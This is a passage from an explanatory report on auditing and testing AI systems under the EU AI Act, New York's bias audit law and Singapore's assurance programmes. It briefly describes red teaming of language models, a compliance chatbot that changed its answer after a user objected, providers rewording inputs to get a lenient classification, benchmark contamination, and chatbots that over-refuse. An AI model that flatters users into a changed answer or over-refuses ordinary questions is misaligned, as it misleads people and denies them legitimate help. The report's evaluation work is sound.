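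One argument for using insurers as evaluators is that they lose their own money when they underestimate a risk. This applies only to harm that leads to a claim, so an insurer has much less reason to care about a job applicant who never learns that hiring software unfairly rejected them. Business customers, such as hospitals, have a direct interest in accurate results, but each would prefer that another customer paid for the audit.

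A central fund comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, and it also lets someone other than the company pick the auditor. But random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, and a firm that is good at testing chatbots may know nothing about X-rays. The fund's managers would have to match auditors to products, and that discretion would make them a target for lobbying. These problems still seem more manageable than those of a market in which the audited company can reward leniency, and even a small levy could pay for many audits. The authors have an interest here too, since several work for organisations that evaluate AI and two work for a company in the AI insurance business.

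### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence before inspections. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

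A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her PIP breast implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have discovered that PIP was not buying the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland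 negligent in a case brought by other patients.

TÜV Rheinland would have passed most everyday tests of independence, since it was a separate company with a legal right to inspect. It failed to find the fraud because it relied on evidence that PIP had time to prepare. Its fee may have contributed, because an assessor that arrives without warning or asks for invoices risks annoying a client, but the case does not prove this. A legal duty to do these things removes the problem, since the client can then expect the same from any other assessor. Two months after the ruling, EU legislators adopted the MDR, which introduced a duty to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

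A software company could commit the same fraud more easily by submitting one version for assessment and selling another. The assessor would notice only by obtaining a copy from a customer or comparing the behaviour of the two versions.

### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.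 An employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. They exclude anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

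Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that this definition covers only who controls the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI audits, adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because employers usually lease these tools. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, neither the employer nor its auditor can typically see the vendor's model or training data.

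For that study, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They found no audit for about 95 per cent of the employers, but the authors explain that nobody can know how many of these employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. If two employers use identical software, only one of them may need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters say they give it. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may have seen a bad result and kept it private. The authors call this situation "null compliance".

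Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with poor results did not publish their audits. Those employers have a motive to withhold them, because the fine for one continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

Enforcement did little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the responsible city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The agency relied on complaints, yet 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached it. It checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17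 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the agency has since gained more money and staff, a data analysis division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. Better-trained staff should catch more errors in the audits that employers publish. When an employer has published nothing, the agency must first find out whether it uses a tool and how much its recruiters rely on it. A stricter definition of the auditor would not help with that. The agency has promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

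## Turning a legal requirement into a test

New York's law gives auditors a formula for comparing groups but no pass mark. The AI Act gives neither for most of its requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider, an evaluator or a standards committee has to turn the Act's general aims into something a person can count, read or try out.

### What Articles 9 to 15 demand

Seven articles contain the requirements. An evaluator can measure some of these on the running system but can check the rest only in documents. Nearly every article also requires some judgement, often because it uses a word such as "appropriate" or "sufficiently".

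| Article | What the provider must do | What a tester can measure | What only documents show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Whether a safeguard works when needed | Which risks the provider considered, and when | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, and look for bias | Each group's share of the data, errors in the labels | Where the data came from | How representative is enough |
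| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file that shows how the system complies | Whether the file describes the version on sale | Almost everything | Whether the explanations are good enough |
| 12, logging | Make the system record events automatically | Whether a test event appears in the log | What the provider planned to record | Which events matter |
| 13, instructions | Tell deployers what the system can and cannot do | Whether users understand the instructions | Whether the required items are there | Whether the wording is clear enough |
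| 14, human oversight | Let people supervise the system, overrule it and stop it | Whether the controls work, how many planted errors people catch | Who has which role | Whether the oversight is effective |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it up | Error rates, also with poor inputs and under attack | The accuracy the provider declares | What level is appropriate |

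Logging comes closest to having a yes-or-no test, because a tester can trigger an event and check whether it appears in the log. Human oversight is much harder to test. A tester can quickly confirm that a recruiter is able to overrule hiring software, but this does not show that a recruiter with three hundred applications to read will ever do so. A tester could plant bad rankings and count how many the recruiters correct, but the Act does not specify how many they should.

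Testing for ethnic bias by comparing error rates between groups requires recording each person's ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators have extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The recital does not mention independent evaluators, who would probably have to work under a provider's or deployer's permission.

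### From legal text to evidence

Researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden have made the most detailed public attempt to turn these articles into a list of checks. Their paper, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), sorts the Act's obligations under 11 headings. Seven are principles that an EU expert group published earlier, such as transparency and human oversight. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divide the headings into 48 sub-requirements and attach to these 66 verification activities taken from international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers.

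For example, Article 14 requires human oversight. One sub-requirement is that a person stays "in the loop", and one activity under it is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time. The evidence might be a record of an operator doing so. Anyone who later doubts the conclusion can trace these steps back from the record to the article.

Each activity has two labels. The first gives its target, which is the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The second classes it as a control, which checks procedures, safeguards and paperwork, or as a test, which observes how the system behaves. Only 13 of the 66 activities are labelled as tests, and five of those concern robustness and accuracy. All seven human oversight activities are labelled as controls, including the one on manual override, which a tester could easily try out.

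Even some of the tests are weaker than the label suggests. In one, the evaluator determines whether anyone has tested the system's resilience by deliberately causing faults. A provider could arguably answer yes even if the system did terribly. The only activity under accuracy is a check of calibration, which is the match between a system's confidence and its record. A system that is right only half the time can be well calibrated, as long as it reports 50 per cent confidence.

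The researchers tried the method on software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries in the resulting list describe completed work, such as trials with heavy simulated traffic and artificial attacks. Others are instructions for later work, such as monitoring the network for changes that could make the model unreliable. The list calls for a detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic and the performance with noisy data, but sets no figures for these. Vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9 to 15 would not apply to this software directly.

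Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as complete or binding, and they deliberately leave out standards for single sectors, such as the standard on risk management for medical devices. The list is useful mainly for making assessments comparable, because two assessors in different countries who work through it will at least look at the same things, even if they disagree about what is good enough.

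### Accuracy and robustness, step by step

The lift controller that uses a camera to detect obstacles between closing doors shows how much the law helps an evaluator decide whether a system passes or fails. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Lift controller | What the Act fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness | The duty |
| Sub-requirements | Detect a person or object in the doorway, also in poor conditions, and fail safely | General aims only |
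| Measure | Share of obstacles missed, and share of closings halted for no reason | **No measure**, but the provider must declare the ones it uses |
| Pass mark | At most 1 obstacle missed in 1,000 | **No number**, but the provider must set one before testing |
| Trials | 3,000 in normal light, 1,000 in dim light | **No number of trials, no list of conditions** |
| Evidence | Trial records, software version, signed test report | What the technical documentation must contain |
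| Decision | Pass or fail | **No rule for dealing with chance** |

The provider needs both measures, because a controller that never closed the doors would miss no obstacles. The provider sets its own pass mark. Article 9 requires it to test against measures and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. This prevents it from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start.

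Suppose the controller misses 2 obstacles in 3,000 trials in normal light, or 0.67 in 1,000. An evaluator who compares that rate with the limit would pass it. But a controller whose true rate was 2.1 in 1,000, more than twice the limit, would still miss two or fewer one time in twenty. An evaluator who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within the limit would therefore fail the controller. To pass, it would need no misses in about 3,000 trials, or no more than two in about 6,300. The Act does not specify which method to use.

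In dim light, the controller misses 12 obstacles in 1,000 trials. Article 15 requires robustness but does not specify how much worse a system may perform in bad conditions. The provider could retrain the model, make the doors stay open whenever the camera has too little light, or rewrite the instructions to limit the intended purpose to well-lit lifts. The last option would let the product pass without changing it, so the evaluator has to ask whether building owners will keep their lifts well lit.

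A notified body that assesses the lift can compare the controller with the light beams that do the same job in older lifts. If the new system misses more hands than the old one, the provider will struggle to argue that its accuracy is appropriate. Hiring software has no such baseline, and it is unclear what a correct ranking would be. If the provider counts a ranking as correct when it agrees with recruiters' past choices, a high score shows that the software reproduces those choices, including any prejudice in them.

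Legislators had good reason not to write numbers into the Act. A single figure for lifts, exam monitoring and credit scoring would be meaningless, and a figure for each product would soon be out of date. The Act's weakness is that it lets the provider choose the figure even where no other rule, standard or older technology limits that choice.

### Harmonised standards

Standards could supply some of what is missing. The European Commission explains that it requests a European standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission then reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

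The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. If the lift company has followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, an authority that doubts the controller has to show that the controller does not comply, which it could do with evidence that the doors close on people's hands. If the company has used its own method, it has to justify that method. Under the Commission's standardisation request, the presumption extends to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 only as far as the standard covers them.

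A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adopted in July 2026, harmonised in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
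| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Working draft in early 2026 |

The first of these, EN 18286, was a draft called prEN 18286 until this summer. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its publication in the Official Journal to 14 October. Between those dates, a provider could buy and follow the finished standard but gained no presumption of conformity from it. The standard changes rather little for testers, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". It sets out how a company should organise its work under Article 17 and covers none of the seven articles on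 the system itself, so the lift company can follow it fully and still have no official limit on how many obstacles its controller may miss.

Risk management is probably next. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for enquiry, the stage at which they comment and vote. Nannini and colleagues report the status of the other five, and also that the standards bodies had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

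A draft standard is confidential until it reaches the enquiry stage, so most of the companies and evaluators who will have to work with it cannot read it before then. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raises the secrecy of the process with the Commission in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November. The secrecy matters because the committees drafting the standards may in effect decide questions that legislators left open, such as what counts as enough testing.

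Even the finished standards may not contain many pass thresholds. The accuracy standard has to cover both lifts and hiring software, so it is more likely to set out how providers should choose and justify a threshold than to specify one. That would still help, because an assessor could then reject a threshold that the provider had not properly justified.

In the meantime, evaluators work from the text of the Act, any drafts they can see, and international standards on subjects such as AI risk management, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. Some also use catalogues of questions from research institutes. All of these can produce useful evidence, but none gives a presumption of conformity.

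### Certifying an emotion recognition system

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, completed one such catalogue before the AI Act was final. It works like a long questionnaire and covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applied the catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was part of RIOT, an art installation that records viewers with a webcam and changes the film according to their expressions.

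The software had to sort faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. An earlier attempt to assess it failed because nobody maintained the original version any more, so its faults could be listed but not fixed. For the new attempt, the researchers rebuilt the software, tested it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness, partly because they lacked time.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
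|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Images before artificial variations | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original's documentation reported accuracy, which looked mediocre but usable. Testing then found a fault that the documentation did not show. The software reported about 27 per cent confidence in its answers, when a blind guess among four emotions would warrant 25 per cent. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its confidence across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The researchers concluded that nobody could depend on the software's answers, even though more than half were right.

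The improved version passed with an accuracy above the minimum of 60 per cent, a threshold the paper does not explain. The gain of 14 points is only approximate, because the first accuracy was measured on the images used to monitor training and the second on a separate test set, and the researchers changed the data in between. They also count the higher confidence as an improvement, which is only partly right. If the average confidence over all test images is 78.7 per cent, the software is now overconfident by about ten points, and the calibration check that Buscemi and colleagues recommend would raise a question about this gap.

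The fairness results depend even more on judgement. Accuracy was 69.8 per cent for women and 66.2 per cent for men. It was nearly 70 per cent for white people, 67 per cent for Asian people and 62 per cent for African Americans. The researchers called the largest gap, 7.85 points, acceptable without saying how large a gap would be unacceptable. The original images had no record of race, sex or age, so the team used other software to label them. Any labelling errors carry over into the fairness figures.

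For people over 70, accuracy was 45.6 per cent. The researchers could not find more pictures of old people and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience, but said the gap would have to be closed before certification for other uses. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.9 per cent, which they accepted because the installation's operator can keep the camera in focus. Accepting both results is defensible for an artwork. But the software passed because the 60 per cent minimum applied to the overall average, and the people who built the software also chose that minimum and decided where it applied.

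Autischer and colleagues say that their result does not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and filling it in is not one of the Act's conformity assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. Because the Act lists emotion recognition among its biometric uses, the law will require assessment by a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements. Until then, self-certification would not be enough, even if it covered all six parts of the catalogue.

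The exercise was still worth doing, because the team had to find out who was in its data to answer the questions about fairness. Companies preparing for an outside assessment could learn a lot from a similar exercise.

### Online compliance checkers

Many companies will start with something much quicker, a website or chatbot that offers to tell them where they stand under the AI Act. One of these tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 of them and examined 12 closely. Eight of the 12 were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as test results or model documentation.

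The tools mostly help a company to classify its system. Ten of the 12 cover the rules on prohibited practices and on which systems are high-risk. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15. In six of the questionnaires, each answer determines the next question, and none of these six covers any of the seven articles, although one comes from the European Commission. This is reasonable for a tool meant only to classify systems, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. A few clicks are enough to establish that software ranks job applicants but not that its training data is representative.

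The researchers ran six invented cases, including a CV screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through the eight questionnaires. This produced 48 reports, which ranged from a few dozen words to more than a thousand, depending on the questionnaire. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23 per cent in collections of text that linguists have used to study hedging. Some caution is justified because ten questions cannot cover everything about a case, but users often could not tell from the reports which missing fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a user could carry out, and many only restated a duty.

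None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One questionnaire classed every system for real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on an older language model, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected.

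That conversation ended with a better answer, but a user can just as easily push a tool toward a worse one. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk category can reword its description until a tool classifies the system as exempt, then keep the report on file as its reasoning for the exemption. An authority that later asks for that reasoning will see only the final answers, not the earlier attempts.

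## Testing generative AI for compliance

Testing is easiest when a system chooses among fixed answers. The X-ray software either flags a collapsed lung or doesn't, so an evaluator can compare its flags with experienced radiologists' diagnoses and count the errors. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound on request. If a hospital uses a language model to draft radiology reports, two drafts may differ in every sentence and both be right, so the evaluator can't simply check them against a single correct text. The model may also write a different draft the next time it gets the same scan.

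The evaluator therefore has to decide what makes a draft good before measuring anything, and small details of that decision matter. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes a testing programme in Singapore, gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure that compares a summary with its source. Some versions require the source to support each statement, while others require only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary that adds a penicillin allergy the source never mentions fails the stricter version but passes the looser one. Averages can also mislead. A summary of a colonoscopy report that contains nine of the ten key facts may score 90 per cent, but a doctor can't safely use it if the missing fact is the number of polyps.

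### Methods of testing

Benchmarks make systems comparable because every system gets the same items and scoring rule. According to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), benchmarks work well for risks that testers can foresee and less well for long conversations and rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if a chatbot handles 200 prompts without a fault, an evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about 1.5 per cent of the time.

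Testers need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. IMDA repeats an estimate by the testing company Guardrails AI that about 10,000 prompts are enough for that level of confidence, but 10,000 prompts give only about a 63 per cent chance.

In red teaming, people try to make the system misbehave and adapt their approach to its answers, so they can find faults that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. In late 2024, IMDA and partners in nine Asian countries had experts in language and culture probe several models for stereotypes. The experts found bias, most often about gender, in responses to everyday requests as well as deliberate provocations. But red teaming can't reliably measure how often a system fails, because the number of faults found depends on the team's skill and persistence. A harmful answer proves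 that the system can produce it, but a team that finds none may have failed to think of the right attacks. Some testers now use a language model to write and refine the attacks, which allows many more attempts.

Marking by human experts is the usual reference, but it is slow and expensive, so many testers use a second language model, known as a judge, to mark the system's answers against a list of criteria. IMDA warns that judges may mark the same answer differently on different runs and tend to favour long answers. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a failure rate. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The measured failure rate will be 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true figure. If experts mark a sample of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct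 for them. For simple criteria, such as whether a date in a summary matches the source, an ordinary program is cheaper and always gives the same result.

Testers can use all of these methods on a model alone or on a finished application, which may add a search function, company documents, instructions to the model and filters. Testing the whole application comes closest to what its users will experience. Testing its parts can reveal faults that a correct answer hides, such as when the search function fetches the wrong document but the model answers correctly anyway. But results from testing an application apply only to that application in the configuration tested, and ready-made tests rarely fit it.

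### COMPL-AI

Most benchmarks for language models are not linked to any law. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), by a team from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, tried to link them to the AI Act. The team started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, derived eighteen technical requirements for language models from its articles, and matched twelve of these to existing or adapted benchmarks.

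| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None, because the team thought this depended on the whole system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; resistance to cyberattacks | Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; no copyright infringement; protection of personal data | None |
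| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations; interpretability; disclosure that the user is dealing with an AI; traceability of generated text | Explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful and toxic content | Environmental impact |

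The suite tests robustness, for example, by repeating multiple-choice questions with spelling mistakes, in other dialects or in different words, and measuring how much the model's accuracy changes. It tests disclosure by asking 74 yes-or-no questions, some misleading, and counting how often the model denies being human.

Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on twelve models, all of which are now several generations old. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall averages ranged from 0.72 for two small models to 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Small models were generally less robust. On disclosure, three models scored 1.00, while Yi-34B scored 0.36. No model scored above 0.63 on absence of discrimination, and GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.50. The overall average obscures this because it weights each area equally and lets a good result in one offset a bad result in another, whereas under the AI Act a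 provider can't excuse discrimination with good results in other areas.

The team states that COMPL-AI "is not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance" and that its results have no legally binding meaning. Without official standards, the team could not determine from a model's score whether the model complied with the Act. It still concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied, mainly because the companies had published too little about their training data. The paper acknowledges that a company might be able to show regulators information it has not made public.

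The project has since added a public leaderboard, although ranking models was not its aim in 2024. It has also become the basis for other tools.

### VERA

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes one of these tools, a dashboard that staff at the bank BNP Paribas developed with researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada. At the bank, engineers run the benchmarks from a command line, but managers without technical training approve the systems. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log, where they found that the score was based on ten responses.

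In VERA, a reviewer can click on a score to see its tests and the model's answers. Each exported document identifies the run that produced its figures, so a later reader can check them. VERA keeps COMPL-AI's twelve benchmarked requirements and also measures the energy each evaluation uses, but not the energy used to train the model. Human reviewers or forms cover the remaining five requirements, and the dashboard labels these results as statements to distinguish them from measurements.

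The dashboard also combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, in which resistance to cyberattacks counts for 35 per cent, toxicity for 25, and privacy and robustness for 20 each. In a demonstration, four small models scored between 59 and 67. About 35 points of each total came from two scores that were the same for every model. The privacy score came from a scan of 230 invented bank documents and did not involve the models. For robustness, the proper test could not run, and every model got full marks on a simpler substitute. Quériaux and colleagues disclose both facts, and the dashboard marks the substitute, but a manager who looks only at the total won't see this.

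Ten people completed a trial of the dashboard. They answered 27 of 60 questions about an evaluation correctly from the raw files and 42 of 60 with VERA. They were also faster with VERA, though that difference could be due to chance. Everyone used the raw files first, so they had practice by the time they used VERA, and nine of the ten were AI researchers. The trial therefore shows little about the compliance staff the bank built the tool for.

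### From a score to compliance

VERA makes it easier to see where a score came from, but a company can use the score as proof of compliance only if the benchmark measures the right property, the law requires that property at that level, and the result holds in real use.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. COMPL-AI's privacy test lacks it. The test gives the model a piece of information about a person, such as a name, and checks whether the model can supply another, such as an email address. The researchers didn't know what most of the models had been trained on, so they took their examples from a public collection of text. Every model got a perfect score. Guldimann and colleagues reasonably blame the test, since a model could have memorised thousands of addresses that the test doesn't cover. The interpretability score has a similar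 weakness because it measures only calibration, which is useful to know but does little to help a user interpret an answer.

Leaked test items can make even a well-designed benchmark invalid. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. A model that can solve 70 per cent of the problems on a test, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, will score about 76 per cent. An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Keeping the questions secret also helps, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

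The second condition often fails because the AI Act requires something other than what the benchmark measures. COMPL-AI tests for copyright infringement by checking whether a model can reproduce passages from copyrighted books. The article it cites requires the provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law, so a provider with no policy would be in breach even if its model got a perfect score. The Act also requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, which a clear notice at the top of a chat window could arguably achieve even if the chatbot runs on Yi-34B. For corrigibility, COMPL-AI cites an article that lists it as a factor in deciding whether to add new uses to the high-risk list, not as a duty for providers.

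Where the law does require the property, it seldom sets a level, as with the lift controller. IMDA likewise rejects a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis application must be more accurate than a general enquiry service. VERA colours its scores by thresholds of 0.40 and 0.70, which Quériaux and colleagues describe as policy choices, so a green score means that the model met the bank's threshold.

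A test result applies to real use only if the test resembles the work. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) notes that mathematics makes up 41 per cent of that test of expert knowledge, so a high score is evidence of almost nothing about how a model would handle customer service. An application can also behave quite differently from the model it uses. A filter may block harmful answers the model would otherwise give, and a connection to customer records adds a risk of leaks.

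In real use, people also ask many questions, often similar ones, but most benchmarks measure how many answers are right on one try. If a system is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated, a clerk who uses it twenty times a day will get at least one wrong answer on nearly half of working days. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life.

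*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, tests how reliably AI models perform tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Given several tries, the same five models could solve every group, so they seem able to do the tasks, but not reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all the wrong answers.

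These figures probably overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers built the groups from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Leaked test items are unlikely to have raised the scores, since Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts and have published only about a fifth of them. The gap between 97 and 86 per cent is more useful to an evaluator than either number, because it shows that an application can pass a single round of testing and still give a wrong answer when a user repeats or rewords the question.

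Bad results are often stronger evidence than good ones. If a tester changes only the name on a CV from a man's to a woman's, and hiring software repeatedly lowers the candidate's rating, the provider has a problem that high scores on other tests can't make up for. If the rating stays the same, the tester knows only that the change made no difference on those CVs. The provider can still include the good result in its technical documentation, with an explanation of why the test suits the product and why the threshold is strict enough.

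### The Singapore pilot

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing the finished application on the work it will do. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, its parent body, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Organisations could not test applications they had built or deployed, and each application had to be in use or intended for use.

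Testers ran ready-made benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific test data for nine, and tried adversarial attacks on seven. The most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications, was finding or creating suitable test data. *Resaro's Bias Audit*, a case study of a tool that writes testimonials, describes the same problem outside the pilot. One of the firms from the pilot had to invent a representative set of prompts because the tool had no users yet.

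Changi General Hospital's application summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. The obvious test is to compare its final text with what a medical expert would have written. The testing firm, Softserve, added two more tests: it compared the key facts the model had extracted with the expert's list, and checked the recommendation against the decision tree in the medical guideline. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the model misread the reports or misapplied the guideline. Ordinary scripts can do both checks, so their results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

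Changi Airport's testers also measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Without such a measure, a chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report shows how testers work but not how well the applications performed. The testers belonged to separate firms, but each deployer decided which risks mattered most, which limited the testers' independence in choosing tests. Some deployers and testers had also chosen each other. Most tests used a few hundred cases, enough to find common faults but not rare ones, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

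In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to its *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

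Singapore is also setting up a scheme to accredit testing firms. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm must show technical competence, sound finances and enough capacity, and renew its accreditation after 12 months. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm tests, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

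## Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

Changi Airport's testers knew what their chatbot was for, so they could decide which answers counted as failures. The company that trains a large language model can't do this for every product its customers may build. One customer may use the model to answer passengers' questions, and another to draft radiology reports.

General-purpose models are a poor fit for product law because every check in it depends on the product's intended purpose. If the provider of such a model had to state a purpose, it could list almost every use, which nobody could test, or exclude every risky use in the small print and leave its customers to deal with those uses. EU legislators instead wrote separate rules for these models that depend on how capable a model is.

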